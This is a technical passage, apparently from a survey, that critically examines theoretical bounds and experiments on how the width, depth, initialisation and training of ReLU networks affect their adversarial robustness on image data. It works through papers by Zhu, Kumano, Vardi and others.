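| NTK | √(L³m/o) e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

As the width m grows, √m rises and e^(−m/L³) shrinks. Their product rises until m = L³/2 and then falls. With ten layers, the peak is at a width of 500. If the network also has ten outputs and He initialisation, the training term drops below the constant term at a width of about 6,700, after which widening hardly changes the bound. Zhu and colleagues interpret the rise as the behaviour of networks with few parameters relative to their data, and the fall as that of networks with many, although the formula does not include the number of training examples.

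Depth lowers the bound under LeCun initialisation but can raise it under He and NTK initialisation. Under LeCun, each additional layer divides the bound of a wide network by about 1.4, so the bound for ten layers is a sixteenth of the He bound. Under He and NTK, the training term grows with depth L as L^(3/2), and Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth hurts robustness. But this growth matters only while the width m is not much larger than L³. At a width of 16,384, the training term is negligible for both two and ten layers, and the He bound is the same at both depths.

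The rising part of the width curve has a weaker basis than the falling part. The proof uses an earlier result about lazy training that requires the width m to be at least of order L³d, but the bound rises only for m below L³/2. For a small digit image with d = 784 pixels, the first width is more than 1,500 times the second, ignoring unspecified constants.

The dependence on width comes entirely from the training term. Before training, a perturbation of length r changes the outputs of a He network by r√(2o/d) in root mean square, at every width and depth. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that wide random networks are more or less robust than narrow ones. In this theory, width can matter only because the weights of a wide network need to move less during lazy training.

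Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for feature learning, but only for two-layer networks early in training. The starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/m^c, where m is the width and c is at least 1.5, much smaller than under the usual rules. The bound then always falls as the width increases. For c = 2 and n training examples, it is proportional to (√(n log m) + n)/m^2.5.

### Measurements of perturbation stability

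Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained fully connected networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and eleven widths from 2⁴ to 2¹⁴ for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then measured perturbation stability. Under He initialisation, perturbation stability rose and then fell as width increased at all five depths, and it was larger in deeper networks. Under LeCun initialisation, it was smaller in deeper networks, as the theory predicts.

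The theory and the experiment agree only in direction. For two layers, the formula gives a peak at a width of 4, narrower than any network in the experiment, yet the measured curve for two layers also rose before it fell. Because the proof leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified, a designer cannot use the theory to predict the width at which the peak will occur.

Depth made a larger difference in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones. Among residual networks, perturbation stability was higher with 34 layers than with 18, and it rose and fell only faintly with width. In two-layer networks with the very small starting weights, perturbation stability was much lower than under He initialisation and fell steadily with width. Shrinking the starting weights further had less effect than the theorem suggests, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that their bound is not tight for such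 small weights.

All these experiments measured perturbation stability, the quantity the theory computes, and they confirm that the theory predicts its trend. They included no attacks and did not measure robust accuracy, so they cannot show whether perturbation stability tracks robustness.

### Three bounds that rank widths differently

Earlier bounds had implied the opposite effect of width. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the expected Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, of a network with Gaussian weights. The bound increases with the number of channels and grows exponentially with depth. *Do wider neural networks really help adversarial robustness?* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound that also increases with width but grows only polynomially with depth. Zhu and colleagues translated both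 results into perturbation stability under NTK initialisation. The table evaluates the three formulas for a network with ten layers and one output. The last row gives the actual root-mean-square change before training, per unit of perturbation length.

| | Formula | m = 1,024 | m = 4,096 | m = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2^((3L−5)/2) √m | 185,000 | 371,000 | 741,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | √(mL) | 101 | 202 | 405 |
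| Zhu and colleagues | √(L³m) e^(−m/L³) + 1 | 364 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Untrained network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas omit constant factors, so only the changes along a row are meaningful. Quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 doubles Huang's and Wu's bounds and cuts Zhu's to a tenth. A designer would therefore choose a narrow network based on the first two bounds but a wide one based on Zhu's.

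The three do not logically conflict, because an upper bound can grow while the quantity below it stays the same. For example, the bound of Huang and colleagues, in Zhu's version, is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a signal. A random square matrix of width m whose entries have variance 2/m stretches one direction by about 2.8, so the eight middle layers contribute a factor of 4,096 to the bound. But the direction that one layer stretches most is unrelated to the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU also removes half of the units each time. On average over random weights, a middle layer leaves the squared length of the perturbation unchanged.

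The factor √m has a similar origin. The last layer's weight vector has length √m, and a change in the hidden signals has its full effect only if it points along this vector. In a random network the change is nearly perpendicular to the vector, so the factor disappears.

The bound of Wu and colleagues also applies only in a limited range. According to Zhu and colleagues, it requires m/(log m)⁶ to be at least L¹². With ten layers and natural logarithms, the smallest width that satisfies this is about 10²², so the bound does not apply to any ten-layer network that anyone could build.

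### Why LeCun and He networks have the same flip distances

The largest effect in Zhu's table is the exponential advantage of depth under LeCun initialisation, but it has no bearing on the robustness of untrained networks because ReLU is homogeneous. This means that multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so in a network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by c also multiplies the final output by c.

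He weights have twice the variance of LeCun weights, so multiplying every weight of a random LeCun network by √2 produces a random He network. With L layers, this multiplies the output at every input by 2^(L/2), which is 32 for ten layers. A positive factor never changes the sign of the output, so the two networks make the same decision at every input and have the same flip distances in every norm.

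The input gradient and perturbation stability also grow by a factor of 32. (The bounds in Zhu's table differ by a factor of 16 because they omit constant factors from the first and last layers.) LeCun initialisation therefore appears to help only because it rescales the network's output.

The same argument applies to NTK initialisation, which differs from He initialisation only in the scale of the first and last layers. This difference multiplies the output by √(d/(2o)). For MNIST, with d = 784 inputs and o = 10 outputs, the factor is 6.3 at every depth. Multiplying all ten outputs by the same factor does not change which is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

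Theorists routinely use homogeneity in this way. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) use it in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* to carry their bounds from one starting variance to another. Homogeneity also explains why Zhu and colleagues find a strong effect of initialisation while the guarantee of De Palma and colleagues does not depend on the variances. That guarantee concerns the distance to a change in classification, and the scale cancels in that distance.

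Dividing perturbation stability by the typical size of the output would correct the measure. The three initialisations would then have the same value for untrained ReLU networks without biases.

When the activation function is not homogeneous, the variance of the initial weights does affect how fragile the random function is. For example, making the first-layer weights of a two-layer tanh network ten times as large changes tanh(t) to tanh(10t) in the formula for the median flip distance, and the median falls from 0.62 to 0.28. Most units are then saturated near −1 or 1, and the few that are not respond very steeply.

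### How scale can matter once training begins

A defender of the view can correctly reply that nobody deploys an untrained network, and that training depends on scale. A lemma of Zhu and colleagues makes the dependence precise. Dividing all the weights of a He network by √2, multiplying its output by 2^(L/2) to compensate, and halving the learning rate gives a network that computes the same function as the original throughout training. Choosing LeCun over He initialisation therefore has the same effect as keeping He initialisation, dividing the output by 2^(L/2) and doubling the learning rate.

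With ten layers, the LeCun network's initial outputs are 32 times smaller, and their derivatives with respect to the weights are 23 times smaller. Training may therefore be slow or stall, as it did for the 30-layer network of He and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between robustness and training difficulty. If training succeeds, the weights must move further relative to their size to produce outputs as large as the labels, which pushes the network towards feature learning.

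The scale of the initial weights can affect the trained network even in lazy training. After lazy training, a network of unlimited width is the sum of the kernel method's prediction from the training labels and what remains of the random starting function once training has cancelled it at the training inputs. LeCun and He initialisation give kernels that differ only by a constant factor, so the predictions from the labels are the same. With ten layers, however, the random remainder is 32 times smaller under LeCun initialisation than under He.

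The remainder may not be negligible. For single-output networks and inputs of length √d, the output of a random He network has a typical size of 1.4, larger than labels of ±1, while that of the ten-layer LeCun network is about 0.04. The remainder adds its own gradient to that of the trained function, so removing the remainder could lengthen the flip distances.

Initialisation could plausibly affect robustness in this way, by changing the trained function, but the perturbation stability of the untrained network does not measure that effect. The MNIST experiments do not isolate it either, because perturbation stability after training still depends on the size of the outputs. The lower values for deep LeCun networks could mean that their decisions are harder to flip, or only that their outputs were smaller after 50 epochs.

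### Average directions and worst directions

Perturbation stability is an average over random directions, but an attacker chooses the worst direction. For a network with d inputs and one output, the worst perturbation changes the output, to first order, √(πd/2) (about 1.25√d) times as much as a random perturbation of the same length does on average. The ratio is 35 for an MNIST digit and 69 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

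De Palma and colleagues prove a corresponding result for complete flips of the decision. Along any direction fixed in advance, a very wide fully connected random network keeps its decision with probability at least 90% when the input moves by up to 6% of its length, regardless of the input dimension d. In the worst direction, the distance needed to flip the decision shrinks as 1/√d.

For networks with one output, the ratio of the worst-case change to the average change depends only on d, so both measures rank networks with the same d in the same order. With several outputs, the rankings can differ. Suppose that ten outputs have gradients of equal length. If the gradients are perpendicular to each other, a perturbation of length ε changes the output vector by at most ε times that length. If they are parallel, the maximum change is √10, or about 3.2, times as large, because one perturbation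 can move all ten outputs together. The root-mean-square change under random perturbations is the same in both cases.

Even the larger change may not affect the decision. If the ten gradients are identical, a perturbation changes all outputs by the same amount to first order, so the largest output remains the largest. Perturbation stability still includes this change in full. A measure of robustness for several classes would have to use the differences between outputs.

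### The steepest slope anywhere

The Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f), is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs, rather than an average. Since the output cannot change faster than this, the flip distance at x is at least |f(x)|/Lip(f). This bound holds for perturbations of any size, so it is a stronger guarantee than a first-order estimate.

The known bounds on the Lipschitz constant of random networks were a poor guide to the effect of depth. Geuchen and colleagues study networks whose weights have variance 2/N in the hidden layers, where N is the width, and variance 1 in the last layer. For one hidden layer, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is √d up to a fixed factor. For ℓ hidden layers, they prove that it is at least √d/4 if the network is wide enough, and at most of order (3√2)^ℓ √d, apart from a factor that is logarithmic in the width. With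 ten hidden layers, (3√2)^ℓ is about 1.9 million, so these bounds allowed depth to have either no effect or an enormous one.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). For sufficiently wide networks without biases, the Lipschitz constant is of order √(d·ln(eℓ)), with matching upper and lower bounds. By this formula, the constant is 1.8 times as large with ten hidden layers as with one, and 2.4 times as large with a hundred. The same dependence on depth holds in the ℓ∞ norm. The exponential growth in earlier upper bounds, including that of Huang and colleagues, therefore does not describe wide random networks without biases.

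"Sufficiently wide" is a demanding condition, because the width must be at least of order dℓ⁶ ln(eℓ). For a 32 by 32 colour image and ten hidden layers, this is about 10¹⁰, up to an unspecified constant factor. For networks with random biases, the upper bound of Dirksen and colleagues still grows as √ℓ, and it is unknown whether the Lipschitz constant does too.

The slow growth that remains is in the slope at the steepest point in the input space. At a fixed input, the gradient of such a network has length of order √d, without the factor √ln(eℓ). Dirksen and colleagues therefore had to compare slopes at many points to detect the growth. A deeper random network is slightly steeper at its steepest point, but it isn't typically steeper at a given image.

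The two differ in a small example from Geuchen and colleagues, where a network with three hidden units computes max(x, y − x) from inputs x and y. Its gradient has length 1 where 2x is greater than y and √2 elsewhere, so the Lipschitz constant is √2. At the input (3, 0) the output is 3, and the Lipschitz constant guarantees a flip distance of at least 3/√2, or about 2.1. The nearest point where the output reaches zero is (0, 0), at a distance of 3, which equals the output divided by the length of the gradient at (3, 0). The guarantee is lower because the Lipschitz constant comes from the steeper region, which does not bring the decision boundary closer to this input.

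## The view that theory shows which networks can be adversarially trained

The theorems so far describe how a random network responds to an attack. Kumano and colleagues instead use random networks to work out which architectures adversarial training can turn into classifiers at all. Their theory predicts that wide networks are better suited to adversarial training than narrow ones, and residual networks better suited than vanilla ones. The better-suited network can be the one that is more sensitive before training.

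### Order and chaos

Mean-field theory tracks two variances through a network. Write N for the width, σ²/N for the variance of the weights and σ_b² for the variance of the biases. Let q_l be the mean square of the signals entering layer l before the activation, and let g_l be the mean square of the loss's derivatives with respect to that layer's outputs. Then

q_l = σ² E[φ(h)²] + σ_b², with h normal of variance q_(l−1),

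g_(l−1) = σ² E[φ′(h)²] g_l, with h normal of variance q_l.

The first equation runs forwards from the input and the second runs backwards from the loss. For ReLU, the factor in both directions is σ²/2, which He's rule sets to one.

A factor of one marks the boundary between the ordered phase, where gradients vanish, and the chaotic phase, where they explode. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, write that too much order prevents a classifier from telling two different inputs apart, while too much chaos makes it treat two similar inputs as very different.

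Shortcut connections move the boundary. In the residual networks of Kumano and colleagues, layer l adds P_l φ(h_l) to its input, where P_l is a fixed random matrix. The gradient flows back through both the layer and the shortcut, so each layer multiplies the gradient's mean square by 1 + σ²/2, which is never less than one. Kumano and colleagues write ω for this per-layer factor, with or without shortcuts. For a piecewise linear activation with slope u for positive inputs and v for negative ones, ω is ασ² without shortcuts and 1 + ασ² with them, where α = (u² + v²)/2. For ReLU, α = 1/2.

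### From one layer to the whole network

An attacker exploits the whole network, but the recursion only relates neighbouring layers. Kumano and colleagues close this gap by using the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around any input. Within that region f(x) = Jx + a, where J is the input gradient (a matrix, if there are several outputs) and a collects the effect of the biases. They prove that in a very wide random network, the entries of J are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance

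ω^L/d,

where L is the number of trainable layers and d is the number of input coordinates.

This distribution does not depend on x, even though x determines which units are active. A unit with weights drawn from a symmetric distribution is active with probability one half at every nonzero input, so changing x changes which units are active without changing the statistics. Kumano and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 10,000 ten-layer networks of width 5,000 and recording one gradient entry from each. The histogram of these entries matched the predicted normal curve, but the histogram for networks of width 10 did not.

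Next, they define the adversarial loss as the largest change in the output that a perturbation of size ε can cause. This differs from the usual adversarial training, which maximises the classification loss on the perturbed input, although some widely used methods also penalise changes in the output. The adversarial loss is at most

ε β ω^(L/2),

where β depends on the norms and on the numbers of inputs and outputs. If ℓ∞ measures both the perturbation and the change in the output, β = √(2d/π). To see why, note that the best ℓ∞ attack moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its gradient entry, so the output changes by ε times the sum of the absolute entries. There are d of them, and each averages √(2ω^L/(πd)). For an MNIST digit with d = 784, β is 22.3. If ℓ2 measures the perturbation and ℓ∞ the output, β is 1 for every d.

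For sufficiently small perturbations, these two formulas equal the loss. For larger ones, it is less certain that they are upper bounds, because the proof evaluates the gradient at one fixed input and an attacker may reach a nearby input where the gradient is larger. In tests on untrained three-layer networks of width 40,000, the measured losses were close to the predicted bounds. A few samples slightly exceeded them, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to the finite width.

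### A more sensitive network that is easier to train

In a ten-layer ReLU network with σ² = 2, ω is 1 without shortcuts and 2 with them. The factor ω^(L/2) is therefore 1 for the vanilla network and 2⁵ = 32 for the residual network, so a small perturbation can change the residual network's output 32 times as much. Kumano and colleagues conclude that residual networks are better suited to adversarial training, although a designer who wanted the lowest sensitivity would choose the vanilla network.

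This is partly because the factor of 32, like the factor between LeCun and He initialisation, raises the output as much as the gradient. Without biases, the typical first-order flip distance is therefore the same in both networks.

The rest of the explanation is that reducing ω lowers the adversarial loss but also weakens the gradients used in training. Backpropagation through all L layers multiplies the mean square of the gradient by ω^L, the square of the factor ω^(L/2) in the adversarial loss. In a vanilla network, ω can fall towards zero, which makes the gradients vanish, but in a residual network it cannot fall below one.

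Kumano and colleagues give another example of the same conflict. Reducing the variance of the input layer's weights from 1/d to 1/d² lowers the adversarial loss in ℓ∞ by a factor of √d. But with the smaller variance, if σ² = 2 and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the output of a vanilla network without biases has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d, or 0.036 for MNIST. As d grows, the output approaches zero for every image, which leaves no signal for training.

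The comparison at σ² = 2 is theoretical. At that variance, the gradient of the ten-layer residual network grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which may be too much for training. If training tolerates a hundredfold growth, ω can be at most 100^(1/10) = 1.58, so σ² can be at most 1.17. Kumano and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that adversarial training lowers σ² until it meets such a condition. They could not test this, because a network that violates the condition at the start is hard to train without numerical errors. Their residual networks started from σ² = 0.01 or 0.1. With ten layers, ω^(L/2) is 1.03 or 1.28, so these networks were only slightly more sensitive than the vanilla ones.

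### How adversarial training shrinks the weights

The formula for the adversarial loss contains the weights only through their mean square. Its derivative with respect to any single weight is therefore proportional to that weight, and gradient descent moves every weight towards zero by the same fraction. For a vanilla ReLU network that starts at the boundary ω = 1, Kumano and colleagues obtain

σ²(t) = σ²(0) · (1 − εβt/(2N)),

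where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. (Their derivation drops a factor of 2 when it squares the updated weight, so the true rate under their assumptions is twice as large. The dependence on ε, β and N is unaffected.) The weights of a wide network shrink more slowly because there are more of them to share the reduction.

Gradients vanish once ω^L falls below some tolerated value c. Inserting the shrinking variance gives the training time at which this happens:

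T = 2N(1 − c^(1/L)) / (εβ).

The time is short for deep networks, narrow networks and large perturbations. When the number of layers L is large, 1 − c^(1/L) is close to ln(1/c)/L, so the width needed for a given training time grows roughly in proportion to depth.

Kumano and colleagues trained vanilla networks of many sizes on MNIST to test the prediction. With 20 layers, a network of width 256 could not fit the training set under adversarial training, but one of width 512 could. With c = 0.0001, T = 160 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires a width of about 300 for 10 layers, 480 for 20 and 870 for 40. They found T = 160 by looking at the results, so the agreement supports the shape of the boundary but not its position. (They give ε as 0.3 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. With 0.3, the required width for 20 layers would be about 1,450, far above the width that sufficed.)

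Deep, narrow networks are hard to train even without an attacker, which could explain the result equally well. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) prove in *How to Start Training* that in a random vanilla ReLU network, the variation in signal size between layers grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. In their experiments, networks with a smaller sum started ordinary training faster. Networks that alternated between widths of 30 and 10 behaved like networks with a constant width of 15, which have the same sum, while networks with a constant width of 20 started faster.

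However, this effect is small at the sizes that Kumano and colleagues used. Twenty layers of width 256 have a sum of 0.08, slightly more than a single layer of width 15. As a control, they also trained vanilla networks in the ordinary way, and every depth and width they tried reached high training accuracy, so the failure was specific to adversarial training.

Small gradients may be only part of the cause, because Kumano and colleagues tested trainability with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update of each weight and can therefore compensate for small gradients. The biases may also be a cause. At the predicted threshold for 20 layers, ω has fallen to 0.63. For an input with coordinates of typical size one, the part of the output that depends on the image then has a mean square of ω²⁰ = 0.0001. With their initial variance of 0.01, the biases contribute about 0.014, or 135 times as much.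 The network therefore gives nearly the same output for every image, which makes it hard to attack but useless as a classifier.

### How far the early theory reaches

Kumano and colleagues say their theory applies only to the initial stage of training. It assumes that the weights remain independent and normally distributed, and that the training time t is much smaller than the width N. They cite evidence that results about early training often extend to trained networks, but say the strict relationship is still unexplored.

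The measurements support the claim that adversarial training shrinks the weights, but only over a very small range. In ten-layer vanilla networks, it reduced the weight variance considerably more than ordinary training, and increasing the width from 1,000 to 2,000 slowed the decline. But the variance fell by less than 0.1% over the 2,000 steps shown, and it must fall by 37% for a 20-layer network to reach the threshold in the formula.

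Kumano and colleagues' assumption that the ordinary loss has no average effect on the weight variance is particularly doubtful over that range. It is reasonable at the start, when the outputs are unrelated to the labels. Once the network classifies most images correctly, larger weights make its correct outputs larger and reduce the usual classification loss. The ordinary loss then pushes the weights up while the adversarial loss pushes them down, and the formula includes only the downward push.

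The formula for the adversarial loss also becomes less accurate during training. Kumano and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 10,000 on unperturbed MNIST images and measured the adversarial loss over 1,000 steps. The gap between the formula and the measured loss widened for three norm pairs, including the pair that uses ℓ∞ for both perturbation and output. They call finding a tight bound for fully trained networks an open challenge.

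### What shortcuts protect

Residual networks avoid the threshold because ω stays above one however small the weights become. If the gradients do not explode at the start, adversarial training only moves the network further from explosion. In the experiments, residual networks did not show the failure that Kumano and colleagues found in deep, narrow vanilla networks.

Earlier work on ordinary training supports the claim that shortcuts prevent vanishing gradients. Yang and Schoenholz show that the similarity between two inputs approaches its limit exponentially fast with depth in a vanilla tanh network, but only polynomially in a residual one. A typical residual network therefore stays near the boundary between order and chaos for many layers.

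Yang and Schoenholz's results also cast doubt on the upper limit in the trainability condition. In a residual ReLU network, the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs grows exponentially on the way back to the input. But the gradient with respect to a weight is the product of that gradient and the signal entering the layer, which is smaller in earlier layers by the same factor. The weight gradients therefore have about the same size in every layer. When Yang and Schoenholz trained residual ReLU networks on MNIST, the best test accuracy came from the starting variances and depths with the largest gradient growth that did not cause numerical overflow, so minimising gradient growth would have given lower accuracy.

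The best starting variance also depended on depth. For tanh networks with the simpler kind of shortcut, the largest σ² that gave the best accuracy was about 170/L, which is 1.7 for 100 layers and 0.85 for 200. Yang and Schoenholz conclude that He's rule, which does not depend on depth, cannot be optimal for residual networks. Their experiments show that a calculation on random networks can predict which starting variance gives the best accuracy after training, but measured accuracy only on unperturbed images.

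### Capacity, width and robust accuracy

A network can fit its training data without being robust. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that small networks learned nothing meaningful when trained against a strong attack, and that larger ones did better. Kumano and colleagues look for a theoretical counterpart to this finding in how adversarial training changes a network's capacity.

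They measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which adds up how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, with each change in proportion to the weight itself. For a vanilla network with K outputs that starts at ω = 1, they obtain

K·L·(1 − εαβLt/N).

Apart from constants, the capacity of a network with depth L and width N is L − tL²/N. Initial capacity grows in proportion to L, but the rate of loss grows in proportion to L². Greater width slows the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a network with 20 layers and width 1,250 loses 1.8% of its initial capacity per unit of t. Halving the depth reduces this to 0.9%, and widening the 20-layer network to 10,000 reduces it to 0.2%. Kumano and colleagues recommend keeping L²/N constant, so doubling the depth requires four times the width. Doubling the width is enough to keep only the percentage loss constant.

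Capacity in this sense is a poor guide to which functions a network can represent. Multiplying the weights in all L layers of a ReLU network without biases by 1 + s multiplies the output by (1 + s)^L, so the Fisher–Rao norm is exactly L² times the squared length of the output. (The formula above has L in place of L² because the derivation ignores correlations between the gradients of different weights; the percentage loss is the same.) The predicted loss of capacity therefore means that the outputs shrink, which by itself does not change the network's decisions.

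The experiments after full training are more informative. Kumano and colleagues adversarially trained residual networks for 200 epochs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the shallowest and deepest networks.

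| Width | MNIST, 5 layers | MNIST, 20 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 5 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| 250 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| 500 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| 1,000 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 67.9 | 66.8 |

Accuracy depended heavily on width and hardly at all on depth. Width also mattered when the networks were the same size. Networks with five layers of width 250 have as many trainable weights as those with 20 layers of width 125, but they reached 45.8% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 8.7%. The networks of width 125 did about as well as guessing among ten classes, even though they had shortcuts.

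The small effect of depth in the table is consistent with the theorem for residual networks. With the starting variance used here, 0.01, that theorem predicts that 20-layer networks lose capacity, in percentage terms, only about 11% faster than five-layer ones. The table does not test the L² term, which belongs to the formula for vanilla networks.

The fixed input layer could also explain some of the rise from 8.7% to 87.9% as width increases. In the networks that Kumano and colleagues define, this layer is a random matrix that converts the d pixel values into N signals and does not change during training. If N is smaller than d, the network can respond only to N random combinations of pixels, and it cannot learn to ignore a particular pixel or to detect an arbitrary pattern. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, so this restriction applies to three of the four widths in the table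 and is most severe at 125. An ordinary network trains its first layer, so it does not have this restriction.

Kumano and colleagues also accept that widening a network does not always make it more robust, as Wu and colleagues had reported for convolutional residual networks on colour images. They explain this by saying that width increases both capacity and sensitivity to perturbations, and that either effect may dominate, depending on the data and the architecture. The theory does not predict which one will. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) adds that greater capacity reduces the training loss much more than it improves robustness on new data. The mean-field theory describes only training.

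### Scaled branches and normalisation

The University of Tokyo (2023) said the result shows that width is necessary for high-quality adversarial training, and left methods for real systems to future work. Real systems often scale their residual branches and normalise their signals, both of which change the calculation.

Scaling the branches of a residual network can avoid the high initial sensitivity in the earlier example. Each layer's contribution is multiplied by a factor η before being added to the shortcut. In the simplified residual network of Kumano and colleagues, this changes ω from 1 + σ²/2 to 1 + η²σ²/2. With σ² = 2, ten layers and η = 1/√10, ω falls from 2 to 1.1, and ω^(L/2) falls from 32 to 1.6. Because ω still cannot fall below one, the shortcut still prevents vanishing gradients.

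Hanin and Rolnick prove a related result for ordinary training. In their residual networks, the mean squared length of the output grows exponentially with the sum of the branch scales. If the scales decrease geometrically, the sum stays finite, and both the output length and the variation in signal size between layers stay bounded at any depth. This makes deep and relatively narrow residual networks easier to start training than vanilla networks of the same shape.

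Normalisation affects the theory more deeply. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each unit's signal to a standard size, using the mean and variance over a batch of inputs. If it directly follows a weight matrix, halving all its weights leaves the normalised signal unchanged. Adversarial training then cannot reduce the output's sensitivity just by shrinking these weights, and the derivation of the threshold for vanilla networks fails. Adversarial training could still shrink the trainable scale factors that usually follow the normalisation, but the formulas do not cover this case.

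Removing one cause of vanishing gradients does not guarantee successful training. Kumano and colleagues cite mean-field work suggesting that batch normalisation makes gradients explode, and experiments that link it to adversarial vulnerability. Hanin and Rolnick point out that batch normalisation does not directly solve the problem of growing or shrinking signals, because it averages over inputs, whereas their results concern averages over random weights at a fixed input. Yang and Schoenholz left batch normalisation and convolutional layers out of their model, and caution that their results may not carry over to the residual networks used in practice.

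## The view that training and data decide robustness

Trained networks are fragile too, but random weights need not be the reason. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) objects that trained networks are clearly not random, so properties of random networks may not carry over to them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) concludes that theorems about random weights cannot account for adversarial examples in trained networks. Both papers prove that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the same data. A designer who accepts this explanation would study the training procedure and data instead of the starting weights.

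### Three networks that fit the same data

Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks with biases. Each training input has length √d and one of two labels, and any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. In the simplest case, they are exactly perpendicular. For example, with d = 3,072 and n = 1,024 training inputs, input i can have the value √d in coordinate i and zero in every other coordinate. Half the inputs are labeled positive and half negative. Any two inputs are 78 apart, so no classifier can have a flip distance above 39 at both inputs in a pair with opposite labels.

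Many networks output exactly +1 at every positive input and −1 at every negative one. Vardi and colleagues compare two of them:

- The thresholded network has one hidden unit per training input, with weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Each unit receives a signal of 1 at its own input and −1 at all the others, where it is therefore switched off. A small perturbation affects only one unit.
- The unthresholded network also has one unit per training input, but with weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Each unit still receives a signal of 1 at its own input, but exactly 0 at all the others, so the slightest push can switch it on. At a positive input, an attacker can switch on all 512 negative units at once, and their small contributions add up.

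A third network, the averaging network, has only two units. One unit's weights are the sum of all positive inputs divided by d, and the other's are the same sum for the negative inputs. An attacker can now use all 1,024 coordinates, because a small change to each shifts the output of one of the two units.

The table gives each network's flip distance at a training input. It also gives the sum of the squared weights and biases, with the two layers scaled to make this sum as small as possible without changing the output.

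| Network | Sum of squares | Flip distance | Share of input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 2,049 | 39.2 | 71% |
| Unthresholded | 37 | 2.4 | 4.4% |
| Averaging | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.1% |

The thresholded network is as robust as any classifier can be on these data, but it needs by far the largest weights. Most of its sum of squares comes from the biases that keep the other units switched off.

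### Why training settles on a fragile network

Training with the usual classification losses favours weights that are small relative to the network's outputs, even though the loss has no penalty on weight size. Theorists call this kind of preference the implicit bias of the training procedure. Once a network classifies every training input correctly, making its outputs larger still reduces the loss, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied these proportions under gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the weights with infinitely small steps. They showed that, in the limit, the rescaled weights satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping the output at least 1 in the correct direction at every training input.

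This preference helps with a linear classifier, because the smallest weights that achieve an output of 1 also give the longest flip distance. With a hidden layer, the smallest weights no longer give the longest flip distance, as the table shows.

Vardi and colleagues prove that the conflict is general for nearly perpendicular data. In every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, adding a single perturbation to the negative training inputs and subtracting it from the positive ones flips the decision at all of them. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, and its length is at most of order √(d/n)/c, where c is the share of the smaller class.

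The proof starts from the first-order conditions, which make each unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. Inputs are added in this sum if their label matches the sign of the unit's output weight and subtracted otherwise. Subtracting a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ from a positive input therefore lowers the signal of every positive unit and raises that of every negative unit. Some negative units may start below their threshold, but the conditions limit how far below. The first part of the perturbation brings them up to the threshold, and the rest pushes the output from 1 to −1. The perturbation is short because the multiple needed is of order 1/n, and a sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors is only about √n times as long as one of them.

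Since the inputs have length √d, the bound is of order ‖x‖/√n for balanced classes. The theorems about random networks have ‖x‖/√d instead, so after training, the number of examples replaces the input dimension in the denominator. The fragile networks in the table are more robust than an untrained ReLU network, whose median flip distance is 0.67. They count as fragile only because the same data allow a flip distance of 39.

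The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow drives the loss to zero. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it also works against every other two-layer network that gradient flow could produce from that data. Experimenters have often observed that an attack designed for one trained network also succeeds against another.

The theorem's weakness is its restriction on the data. It holds for at most (d + 1)/(3(s + 1)) training examples, where s is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. For d = 3,072, the limit is 1,024 examples if the inputs are perpendicular, but only about eight if they point in random directions.

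Experiments suggest that the effect extends well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 on random points with random labels, in dimensions d from 100 to 1,000. The largest training sets had d^1.5 points, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. Moving points a distance far below √d along a single direction flipped the network's classification of every point whose output was within 10% of the smallest output. These made up at least 92% of the training points in every setting.

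Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 hardly changed the length of the perturbation. This is direct evidence against using width to make such networks robust, but only for one direction of attack. The shortest perturbation across all directions could still depend on width.

### Clusters and averaged features

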